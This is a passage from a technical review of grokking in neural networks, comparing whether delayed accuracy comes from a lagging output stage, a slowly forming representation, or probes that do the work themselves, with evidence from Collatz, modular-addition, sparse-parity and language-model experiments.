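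Such a test needs an untrained encoder as a control. Six decoder layers can learn a lot on their own, and even a random encoder passes on the input digits in some form. If a decoder could learn the whole Collatz step from a random encoder's output, its success with the step-2,000 encoder would not be evidence of what training had added by then.

Gomezjurado ran something close to the direct test. New decoders trained on encoders from steps 2,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 reached between 65% and 80% accuracy, and the later encoders gave no advantage. The network's own accuracy at step 2,000 was 35% in this comparison, so the early encoder could support about twice the accuracy the network was getting from it. I think this is the study's strongest evidence for the lag.

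It also makes a sudden improvement in the encoder a less likely cause of the jump, since encoders from before and after the jump performed about equally well.

Even so, 80% is far below the 97.8% that new decoders averaged on a converged encoder. Unless the decoders in this comparison had much less training, the encoder must have become considerably more useful after step 50,000, when the parity probe had long been near its ceiling. These figures are a reason to keep training an encoder after the probes for remainders level off, although Gomezjurado suggests that developers could stop then.

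Two experiments with other tasks show how a decoder behaves when its encoder is fixed. In the first, Gomezjurado froze a converged one-step encoder and trained new decoders to apply the Collatz step twice. These decoders also plateaued before improving late, so a decoder can cause such a delay. However, the one-step encoder may have lacked something that two steps require, in which case the decoders were also compensating for what the encoder lacked.

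The second experiment used a frozen encoder from a network that finds the greatest common divisor of two integers. A new Collatz decoder on top of it stayed at 9.5% for 178,000 steps. Evidently a six-layer decoder can't always make up for an unsuitable encoder, although a random encoder might preserve the digits better than one trained for another purpose.

### What the decoder uses during the delay

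In Gomezjurado's test, deleting the parity direction from the encoder states lowered accuracy by up to 8.2 percentage points during the plateau. The deletion would have made no difference if the decoder could not yet read parity. The decoder was therefore already using parity to some extent, and its poor accuracy must have had some other cause as well.

After training converged, Gomezjurado deleted larger sets of directions, up to 15 at once for n modulo 16. Deleting the directions for the rough size of n lowered performance by 14.1 points, while deleting those for any one of the remainders lowered it by at most 0.1 points. Gomezjurado proposes that the decoder first relies on one simple parity cue and later on many overlapping ones, so deleting the directions for any one remainder has little effect.

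The attention patterns also suggest that the decoder changed. At step 66,000 of the reference run, one head accounted for 89% of the attention to the last input digit when the decoder began to write. Its share was 21% at step 70,000, during the steepest part of a late fall in the loss. Three of four runs had a dominant head of this kind at some point in the plateau. The decoder was reorganising as performance improved, but the timing does not show whether it was responding to changes in the encoder.

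Experiments with decoder depth suggest that the encoder does much of the arithmetic. A network with a one-layer decoder ended at 92.4% on odd integers, close to the 93.6% of a four-layer decoder, and reached 80% at step 44,000 instead of step 102,000. Decoders with two or six layers stayed below 90%. One layer has limited capacity to compute a chain of carries, so the encoder probably supplies a good part of the result. If so, the encoder's useful structure includes much more than parity, and probing for the carries of 3n + 1 at each checkpoint would better show when that structure forms than a parity probe would.

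Long carries were a large part of the difficulty. When Gomezjurado removed odd integers with a carry depth above two from the training data, accuracy on odd inputs stalled at 38.3%, while accuracy on even inputs stayed at 99.9%. Training the network on more long carries did not help either. Accuracy on odd inputs remained at 91.5%, and accuracy on even inputs fell to 26.9%.

### The effect of the number base

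Gomezjurado trained networks in 15 number bases for 500,000 steps each. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Base | Even | Odd | All integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 33.4% | 58.3% | 45.8% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 87.3% | 93.6% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 48 | 97.4% | 90.0% | 93.7% |

Carries partly explain this. If 3 divides the base b, then 3d_i leaves a remainder of at most b − 3 when divided by b, and an incoming carry, which is at most 2, cannot raise it to the next multiple of b. Each carry therefore depends on a single digit. In base 8, an earlier carry can change the carry out of a 2 or a 5. Networks that Gomezjurado trained on 3n + 1 alone needed about 400 distinct training integers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8.

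The rule has exceptions. Accuracy was lower in base 48, which is divisible by both 2 and 3, than in base 8. It reached 99% in bases 4 and 10, which are not divisible by 3. Base 3 has no carry chains, but parity depends on every digit, and accuracy was under 50%.

Gomezjurado attributes the effect of the base to the decoder, but changing the base changes both what the encoder reads and what the decoder writes, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The binary network's collapse points to the encoder. The network's accuracy peaked at 56% at step 16,000 and then fell to zero, as the effective number of dimensions in the encoder's states dropped from 5.2 to 1.0 between two checkpoints. Base-2 networks do not always collapse, since the six trained from scratch in the transplant experiment still averaged 36.5% accuracy at step 300,000.

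### A harder Collatz task with the opposite order

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, had earlier trained networks on a longer Collatz calculation. Starting from an odd integer, it replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. From 7 the sequence goes up through 11 and 17 to 26, then down to 13, so the answer for 7 is 13. With k upward steps and k′ downward steps, the answer is

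κ(n) = ((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

When n is 7, k is 3 and k′ is 1. The last binary digits of n determine both numbers. k is the number of 1s at the end of n's binary form, and both k and k′ are 1 exactly when that form ends in 001.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, with n up to a trillion. Accuracy rose in sudden steps, to the same levels in every base. At each step, a network went from almost complete failure to near-perfect accuracy on one more class of integers that share a binary ending. The base-11 network, for instance, learned only the endings 001 and 1011. These cover 25% and 12.5% of odd integers, which accounts for its final accuracy of 37%.

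In over 90% of wrong answers, the network did the right kind of calculation but with the wrong number of steps, usually the largest it had learned so far. Exact-match accuracy therefore greatly understated what the networks could compute. To that extent, the study supports the view that networks learn structure before their answers become correct.

These networks, however, learned in almost the reverse order of Gomezjurado's. They could already do the arithmetic and only later learned about remainders modulo powers of 2, which determine how many steps to take. In Gomezjurado's network, the remainders were decodable early and the arithmetic for odd numbers came late. The two results do not conflict, because long binary endings are harder to identify than parity, but they make it doubtful that networks generally find the structure of an input before learning to calculate with it.

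Charton and Narayanan's networks also had only one decoder layer, after four encoder layers, and the best reached 99.7%. The encoder very likely did most of the calculation. Their binary network scored over 95%, so binary notation is not in itself an obstacle to learning Collatz calculations.

### Networks without a separate decoder

Gomezjurado looked for the same gap in Pythia-1.4B, a pretrained language model. Before any training on the Collatz task, probes recovered n modulo 16 and the answer modulo 8 with 100% accuracy, while the model got no answers right. After 500 steps of training on the task, it got at least 97% right. Gomezjurado calls this the sharpest case of the gap. But nothing in the model's earlier training had linked these inputs to the Collatz rule, so we would expect it to score zero whatever its hidden states contained. Both quantities depend only on the last two digits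 of the input, and similar probes scored between 73% and 94% on them in a smaller Pythia model with random weights.

The intervention in this model is more persuasive. At step 200, when the model answered 84.5% of problems correctly, deleting the 15 directions for n modulo 16 at layer 4 reduced its accuracy to 4.3%. Deleting 15 random directions reduced it by half a percentage point. The model already depended on the information that the probe read at that layer.

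On four-digit addition, a probe for the units carry scored between 78% and 87% from the start, while the model's accuracy stayed below 14% for about 2,000 steps. A probe that had access to only one of the two units digits would score about 75%, so the probe's scores are weak evidence that the model had computed the carry before it learned to give the answer.

Gomezjurado also trained 12-layer networks from scratch, without an encoder. Their accuracy was zero in all five bases, although probes in the early layers recovered the last digit and the remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8 almost perfectly. In a separate experiment, networks of this type reached 100% accuracy in base 8 when trained on 64,000 distinct integers. The earlier failure, which could not be inferred from the high probe scores, probably had more to do with the training set-up than with the architecture.

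### When the output weights of language models form

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined the lag during language-model pretraining. Gomezjurado's readout is a decoder of several layers, but theirs is only the model's last matrix, which holds one row of weights for each token. The model scores a token by multiplying its row with the final hidden state h. After "The keys to the cabinet", it prefers "are" to "is" when

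h · (w_are − w_is) > 0

where w_are and w_is are the rows for the two words. A probe for singular and plural can use any direction that separates them. If the hidden states separate them along a direction that w_are − w_is does not yet point in, the probe will succeed while the model guesses.

He and colleagues compared the two at successive checkpoints of Pythia models. They also tested whether the output matrix from another checkpoint would do better on the same hidden states. The table shows the tasks on which the probe was close to chance before training, except one that closely resembles the others.

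| Model and task | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Best other matrix, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement across a phrase | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |
| 1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |

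In the agreement tasks, the probe was much more accurate than the model's own answers at step 512. For simple agreement and agreement across a phrase, the model's answers had improved by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, so the lag lasted at most a few hundred of the 143,000 training steps. The probe had no such lead on "himself" and "herself".

None of the intermediate output matrices did better than chance on the hidden states from step 512. If only the output matrix had needed more training, a later one should have worked, so the hidden states probably had to change too.

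Predictions of ordinary text give clearer evidence of a lagging matrix. Replacing Pythia-1B's output matrix at step 256 with the one from step 1,000, while keeping the hidden states from step 256, lowered the prediction loss by 1.50 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms). At step 512 the gain was 0.15 nats. However, the test text came from Wikipedia in nine languages and was only 2.3% English, while Pythia's training data is nearly all English. For English at step 256, the best matrix lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, and the one from step 1,000 raised it by 0.73 nats.

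He and colleagues also described the matrix's rows at every checkpoint as combinations of a shared set of directions and measured how those combinations changed. In three Pythia models, the changes were most concentrated between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, word categories such as types of noun became decodable from the rows by step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, another open model, the corresponding peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

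In their last experiment, they intervened in training by varying the learning rate of the output matrix, which sets the size of the adjustments made to it at each step, in small models of 31 million parameters. Raising this rate made the matrix develop earlier and reduced the early gap between a probe for how common the next token is and the model's own predictions. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

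This is better evidence for a lagging output stage than a transplant from a finished network, because the intervention happens while both parts are still learning. Raising the decoder's learning rate in the Collatz network would be a comparable test. It would not isolate the decoder completely, because the encoder learns from error signals that pass through the decoder. The language model experiments have a similar limitation, since the hidden states changed along with the output matrix. He et al. also had only one training run per setting. The output matrix held about 42% of the parameters in their small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

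## The view that the useful representation itself forms slowly

A probe can also succeed early because it has found one part of an unfinished solution. On this view, a network from which a probe can decode parity at step 2,000 spends most of the plateau building the rest of its representation. Accuracy stays flat because it measures only whether each answer is correct, and the hidden states can improve for a long time before any answer changes.

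### Weak correlations in sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) shows how a network can make such progress on sparse parity, a task one might expect it to solve only by luck. Each input is a list of n bits that are either −1 or +1, and the label y is the product of k of them. The same k bits matter for every input, but the network has to find out which. Knowing only some of them doesn't help predict the label, since someone who knows three of four relevant bits can still only guess.

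Gradient descent does better because each training step carries a faint trace of the relevant bits. Consider one hidden unit that outputs w·x + b when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the average step changes the unit's weight on bit i in proportion to

E[y · x_i · active(x)]

where E is the average over inputs and active(x) is 1 when w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, it also occurs in y, and the two copies cancel because x_i² = 1. That leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y · x_i is a product of k + 1 bits.

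Suppose that 4 of 41 bits are relevant, every weight is 1 and b is 0. The unit is then active when most of the bits are +1. Its activity is weakly correlated with the product of any three bits, and even more weakly with the product of any five. The quantity averages about −0.0016 for a relevant bit and 0.00013 for an irrelevant one, so the relevant weights change about 12 times as fast. In a single example it is −1, 0 or +1, so the signal is distinguishable from noise only after roughly 200,000 examples.

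At first, the 37 irrelevant weights dominate a hidden unit's input, and accuracy stays near 50%. Accuracy rises once the relevant weights have moved far enough from the others for the output layer to compute the parity from several such units. Training a new output layer before that point would help little, because the hidden units barely distinguish the relevant bits from the rest.

Chou and colleagues credit Barak and colleagues with bringing progress measures into the study of grokking. Progress measures change more smoothly than accuracy and so reveal improvement earlier. For sparse parity, Barak and colleagues based theirs on the gap between relevant and irrelevant bits. But their proof applies to training on a constant supply of new examples, where the network has no fixed training set to memorise. In grokking, the network memorises its training set before it generalises, so any explanation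 of the delay has to account for memorisation.

### Trigonometry in modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed hidden progress in a network that does memorise first, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how a one-layer transformer computes (a + b) mod 113. The network turns each number into angles. For a frequency k, it represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. It then combines them as in the identity

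cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

and the corresponding one for sin(ω(a + b)). To score a candidate answer c, it adds up the following quantity over a handful of key frequencies:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency is not enough in practice, because with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With k = 40 the same answer scores −0.61, so the two frequencies together give it 0.39, compared with 2 for the right answer. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) gives the general identity that, over all 112 nonzero frequencies, the cosines add up to 112 for the right answer and −1 for every other answer.

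Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure it separately from memorisation. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's output scores and recomputed the error, which measures how well the trigonometric mechanism performs by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs, which shows how well the network could still do from memory. During the plateau, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose while accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed, so the mechanism was forming gradually. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost its memorised component in what they call the clean-up phase.

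This result supports the slow-representation view for most of the plateau, but less so at the end. By the clean-up, the trigonometric mechanism already favours the right answers, but memorised terms in the output scores outweigh it. The last part of the delay therefore somewhat resembles a lagging output stage. These two measures are also of limited use for forecasting because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network.

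### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. If a network's weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, its output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which lists how much each weight affects the output, depends only on the input and the starting weights. In what researchers call the lazy regime, training amounts to fitting a linear model on these fixed features. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

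The neural tangent kernel makes the distinction measurable. It assigns each pair of inputs the dot product of their gradients, so the value is large if the same weight changes affect both inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the lazy phase as the time when this kernel stays close to its initial value, and the rich phase as the time when it becomes better aligned with the task. Grokking follows if the initial features can fit the training examples but generalise badly, and improve only later.

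Multiplying a network's output by a large constant can make the network lazier, because very small weight changes are then enough to fit the training labels and the features hardly move. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues developed their theory for a two-layer network that learns a polynomial. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) compares how long the classifier and the representation take to converge. Its theorems concern deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers. In these networks the classifier converges before the representation, which is the reverse of the order that the lagging-output view proposes.

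### Testing whether the representation stands still

On a strict reading, the lazy-to-rich account implies that the representation does not improve until held-out accuracy starts to rise. Chou and colleagues tested this on modular addition, sparse parity and permutation composition (finding the combined effect of two reorderings of five objects). They trained a transformer and a simpler fully connected network on each task, with three random seeds.

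In symbols, their split between encoder and readout is

f(x) = W · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the final hidden state and W is the last matrix. They refitted W on the network's own training examples, with strong weight decay to discourage memorisation.

Even the refitted W's accuracy can stay the same while the representation improves, because it depends only on the best available direction. For example, suppose two classes of points in a plane have centres at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis and a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best linear readout is right 97.7% of the time, whatever the vertical spread. A readout tilted by 45° is right 97.5% of the time if the vertical standard deviation is 0.2, but only 65% of the time if it is 5. Reducing the vertical standard deviation from 5 to 0.2 would therefore make the representation much easier to use without changing the best probe's accuracy.

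Chou and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary can still separate two classes in half of the random projections of the hidden states onto a subspace of that size. If the classes remain separable in most projections, many different readouts can tell them apart, so a lower critical dimension means a better-organised representation.

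The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training, with no sudden drop when the networks grokked. On training examples, between about 20% and 80% of the total fall came before held-out accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and network. On held-out examples it was between about 5% and 50%. (The transformer grokked sparse parity in only one of its three runs.)

The figures for held-out examples are more relevant. A network that memorises its training pairs will tend to separate them by label, so part of the early fall on training examples may have little to do with generalisation. At the low end of the held-out range, 95% of the fall came after accuracy began to rise, which is close to what the strict lazy-to-rich account predicts. At the high end, about half of the fall came while accuracy was still flat.

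Chou and colleagues argue that the readout, meanwhile, learns quickly and overfits the training data. Their evidence comes from the alignment between the hidden states and the labels, which is high when inputs with the same label have similar hidden states. Under idealised assumptions, alignment is proportional to the initial rate at which a new linear readout's error would fall. After the network had fitted its training data but before it grokked, alignment was much higher on training examples than on held-out ones. The difference then shrank towards zero. The difference was much smaller in versions of the tasks that they had set up to avoid grokking.

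However, this measure uses only the hidden states and the labels, not W, so the difference shows that φ organised the training examples better than the held-out ones. A readout trained on such hidden states would probably be biased too, but the more direct conclusion is that the representation itself had not yet generalised.

### Grokking on images of digits

The refitted readout is more informative in a well-known example with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on MNIST by greatly enlarging a network's initial weights and training it on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. When Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with initial weights six times their usual size, the refitted readout's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose before the network grokked, so training was making the representation worse. The network's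 own readout also overfitted, with a much larger gap between training and held-out accuracy than the refitted readout.

So the late improvement was partly a recovery from damage that the training recipe caused. Held-out accuracy ended at about 80%, although a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared, and so did the signs of a degraded representation and an overfitted readout. Chou and colleagues changed both conditions together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

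In *Deep Grokking*, an earlier study with a similar method, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained a deeper, 12-layer network on MNIST with initial weights eight times the usual size and fitted probes to every layer. Whenever test accuracy rose, so did the accuracy of the probes at all layers. This seems to be good evidence that the useful representation forms slowly, since the hidden states were not already adequate before the output improved. But because the initial weights were so large, the result may not hold for networks with normal ones.

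### Injecting structure into a network

If the delay is the time a network needs to form the right structure, supplying that structure early should shorten it. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tried this with a one-layer transformer that learned (a + b) mod 97 from 30% of the possible pairs. The total loss was

L = L_answer + λ · L_group

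where L_answer is the usual error on the answers. L_group falls when the hidden states of inputs in the same group become more similar to one another and less similar to the rest. The constant λ, which was 0.1, 0.3 or 1, sets the strength of this second term.

Howe varied only the grouping. In the true condition, pairs with the same value of (a + b) mod 97 formed a group. In the wrong-but-coherent condition, the groups depended on (a − b) mod 97. That quantity is wrong for the task, but a network can compute it from the same cosines and sines of a and b. In the random condition, the groups had the right sizes but no relation to the inputs, so the network could only memorise them.

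A follow-up paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added two more groupings. The first grouped pairs by the tens that each number falls in, so (23, 48) went with (27, 41). These bands are easy to learn but do not suit periodic features. The second matched each pair only with its mirror image, such as (3, 8) with (8, 3), so it required no knowledge of the answers. A run counted as successful if it reached 95% accuracy on held-out pairs within 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

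| Training condition | Successful runs | Median speed relative to plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| True groups | 22 of 30 | 0.8 to 1.25, depending on λ |
| Wrong-but-coherent groups | 14 of 15 | 0.8 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |
| Groups by tens | 1 of 15 | – |
| Mirror images | 15 of 15 | 2.7 |
| Plain, with the weight norms of true-group runs | 0 of 15 | – |

Howe concludes that the delay is the time it takes to form the right representational structure, where "right" means that the structure can be built from the features of the final solution. The results in the table don't establish the first half of this conclusion. Random groups and groups by tens prevented generalisation, but they would do so even if the lagging-output view were correct. The network computes its answer from the same hidden state that L_group reshapes, and no readout could recover the sum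 from a state that doesn't contain it in usable form.

The true groups are a better test, and their effect was mixed. They caused 8 of 30 runs to miss the deadline, while plain training succeeded in every run. They sped up the median run only at the highest λ. In the best case, a network generalised after 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500. The mirror-image result supports the account more consistently, because a small amount of correct structure sped up the median run without causing any failures.

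Weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, complicates all these comparisons. Truong and colleagues had found that grokking takes exponentially longer when the norm is held at a higher value, and the true groups raised it from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To isolate this effect, Howe recorded the norm of each true-group run and imposed the same values on plain training from the same starting weights. None of these 15 runs generalised, so the higher norm was harmful by itself, and the true groups allowed most networks to generalise despite it.

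With the true groups and a norm fixed at 45, all ten networks generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the speed of plain training. Howe attributed this speed to the norm alone, after finding that plain training with a norm of about 45 was just as fast. The injected structure did make a great difference at higher norms. Each 10 units above the optimum made plain training at least 31 times slower, but training with the structure only 1.22 times slower. There were only three runs for each norm value.

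The timing of the treatment also mattered. When the true groups were used for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7. The same treatment between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 gave a median speed-up of 2.1. Since plain training took a median of about 20,000 epochs, a typical network must have needed several thousand more epochs after the early treatment ended. The experiment does not show whether the network spent them completing its representation or learning to read it.

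Howe also found that in all 51 runs that generalised in the first paper, at least one measure of structure had passed a low threshold before accuracy reached 95%. In the true-group runs, held-out inputs with the same answer became more similar thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. This order, too, could come from either a slowly forming representation or a readout that was slow to exploit one.

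### Where the two accounts predict different results

Both accounts predict that a probe for a single intermediate feature, such as parity, can succeed long before the model's outputs are correct. They differ on whether the hidden states at that time are sufficient for the whole task.

| Test | Prediction if the output stage lags | Prediction if the representation forms slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the hidden states from the plateau and train a new output stage | It reaches nearly the final accuracy | It levels off well below that |
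| At each checkpoint, refit a readout for the answer itself | It improves well before the network does | It improves at about the same time as the network |
| Speed up learning in the output stage only | The delay shrinks | The delay hardly changes |
| Supply useful structure to the hidden states early | The delay hardly changes | The delay shrinks |

On the first test, the latest evidence from the Collatz network favours a useful representation that forms slowly. In a revised version of the study, which drops the claim that the decoder is the bottleneck, Gomezjurado trained new decoders for 1,000 steps each on frozen encoders from several checkpoints. The decoders reached 30% accuracy with the encoder from step 2,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 94% with the one from step 500,000. This contradicts the earlier comparison, in which later encoders gave no advantage. The new result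 comes from a single run, though, and the decoders trained on early encoders may not have levelled off by 1,000 steps.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan carried out the second test on modular addition, with mixed results. They first trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31. At each checkpoint they fitted a ridge regression from the hidden activations to the answer, using only the training pairs. This readout reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own outputs reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. By this measure, the hidden layer took about 6,500 updates to become good enough and the network's own readout took another 3,100 to 5,200 to catch up, so each account explains part of the delay.

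The representation also kept changing while the readout caught up. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured how much of the variation in the hidden activations depended only on the sum a + b. This share rose from about 2% at update 4,500 to about 12% at update 12,000. So the hidden activations were already good enough for the refitted readout, but they may have become easier for the network's own readout to use, as in the example of the two classes with different vertical spreads.

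They also proved that a network's output can lag in this way throughout a period of training. With starting weights they constructed for the proof, the refitted readout is accurate from the first update, but the network's own output becomes accurate only at the last. The initial hidden units in this construction can already represent any function of the two inputs. The proof does not establish that training from ordinary random weights would produce such a lag.

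In one-layer transformers that added modulo 113, by contrast, the refitted readout reached 50% accuracy later than the network in all ten runs, by a median of 1,200 updates. The ridge regression partly caused this delay, so the delay is not clear evidence of a slow representation. The regression gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies of the answer, but the hidden states contained only 7 to 13 of them. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted it to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, the refitted readout was ahead of the network in every run, by a median of 700 updates.

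Applying the same restriction to the network's own output scores improved them by about as much. The network's last matrix could evidently already read the right frequencies, so the better answers required no refitting. During those 700 updates, memorised material in the remaining frequencies limited accuracy. The network had yet to lose this material, as in the clean-up phase that Nanda and colleagues described.

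## The view that the probe, not the network, may be doing the work

Researchers train a probe on its own set of labelled examples, so its score reflects both what the network encodes and what the probe has learned. The lagging-output and slow-representation accounts both treat the score as a fact about the network alone. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that the score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's data. Changing the probe or its data can change the score while the network stays the same.

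Training a classifier on a camera's pictures does not show that the camera has learned to classify images. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* makes this comparison with probing and adds a toy example. Suppose a language has three word classes and a network's hidden states distinguish only two of them. If the states also encode each word's identity, a probe can memorise which words belong to the third class, and the network will seem to distinguish all three.

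The objection is weaker when a probe's score rises during training. If researchers fit the same kind of probe to the same inputs at every checkpoint, any rise beyond noise must come from a change in the hidden states, because a probe that computed the feature entirely by itself would score well from the start. The objection is strongest when the score rises little or not at all. For example, Gomezjurado's probes recovered remainders from Pythia-1.4B with 100% accuracy before the model had any training on the Collatz task.

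### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A probe with enough adjustable weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with what the network represents. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a linear classifier can fit, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. There are 2^p ways to give each of p points one of two labels. Suppose that the points lie in N dimensions and are in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly is

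C(p, N) = 2 Σ_(i=0)^(N−1) (p−1 choose i)

The proof adds the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the first p points extends to at least one separable labelling of p + 1 points, and to two if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) of the labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

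A probe also has a constant b, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 has the same effect, so N is the width of the hidden state plus one. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states the bound in this form. For the four corners of a square, N is 3 and the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. A linear probe cannot produce the other two, which give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, as the parity of two bits does.

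When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and comes to 2^p, so the probe can fit any labelling. For example, a study might have 200 labelled examples, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and a hidden state of width 1,024, which makes N 1,025. If the 160 training states are in general position, a linear probe can fit all 2^160 labellings, including random ones, so perfect training accuracy is worthless as evidence. Even with 2,050 training examples, the probe could still fit half of the possible labellings.

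This doesn't explain a high score on held-out examples, because a probe fitted to random labels would get only about half of the test examples right. But many different directions fit the training data perfectly, and which one the probe learns depends on the penalty and the optimiser. The only evidence for decodability is then the score on the 40 test examples.

An accuracy of a on n test examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). With 40 examples, that is 7.9 percentage points at an accuracy of 50% and 4.7 points at 90%. A probe that only guesses will score 65% or more in about one test out of 25. The difference between two such accuracies, for example on real and random labels, has a standard error of up to 11 points if their errors are independent. Reducing the standard error of a single accuracy to one point takes up to 2,500 test examples.

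Sampling error is a fairly small concern for Gomezjurado's parity probes, because testing on 1,000 integers keeps the standard error below 1.6 percentage points. It is a bigger concern for Dalton's carry probes, which have small datasets and modest scores.

### When hidden states are not in general position

Cover's count can also greatly overstate what a probe can fit. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that the assumption of general position usually fails when data have a low-dimensional structure. The number of separable labellings then depends on how many dimensions the data span, and they prove that it is lower than Cover's formula gives for the full width.

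Suppose, for example, that a probe is trained to detect carries from a hidden state that stores the units digits of two numbers separately, with one direction for each possible value of each digit. The 100 pairs of digits produce 100 different states, which span only 19 dimensions however wide the network is. Häberle and Bölcskei's bound then allows fewer than C(100, 19) separable labellings, less than one in ten billion of the 2^100 possible ones. The carry is one of the separable labellings because a linear probe can add the two digits.

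Parity in base 8 is different because it depends only on the last digit, which has eight possible values and therefore 256 possible binary labellings. If the states for the eight digits are in general position, a linear probe can fit all 256 labellings, and parity is no easier to fit than the others. A high parity score might therefore mean only that the network keeps the last digit in a readable form.

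### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The probe's real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

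For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever that word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a number. They drew these tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that guessing would work about equally well in both tasks. ELMo could not have learned the random tags during its training, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

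| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All five probes are about equally accurate on the real task, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. But the large nonlinear probe learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have memorised many of them word by word. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the random tags much harder to learn and barely lowered accuracy on the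 real ones.

Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. With 45 tags and vectors of width 1,024, it has about 46,000 parameters, enough to memorise the tags of many common words.

The same design works for arithmetic. For parity in base 8, a researcher could give each of the eight possible last digits a random label and fit a probe to those labels. If the hidden states just stored the last digit, a probe would do as well on the random labels as on parity, so its selectivity would be about zero. A parity score of 99.7% would be more informative if reported with the control score.

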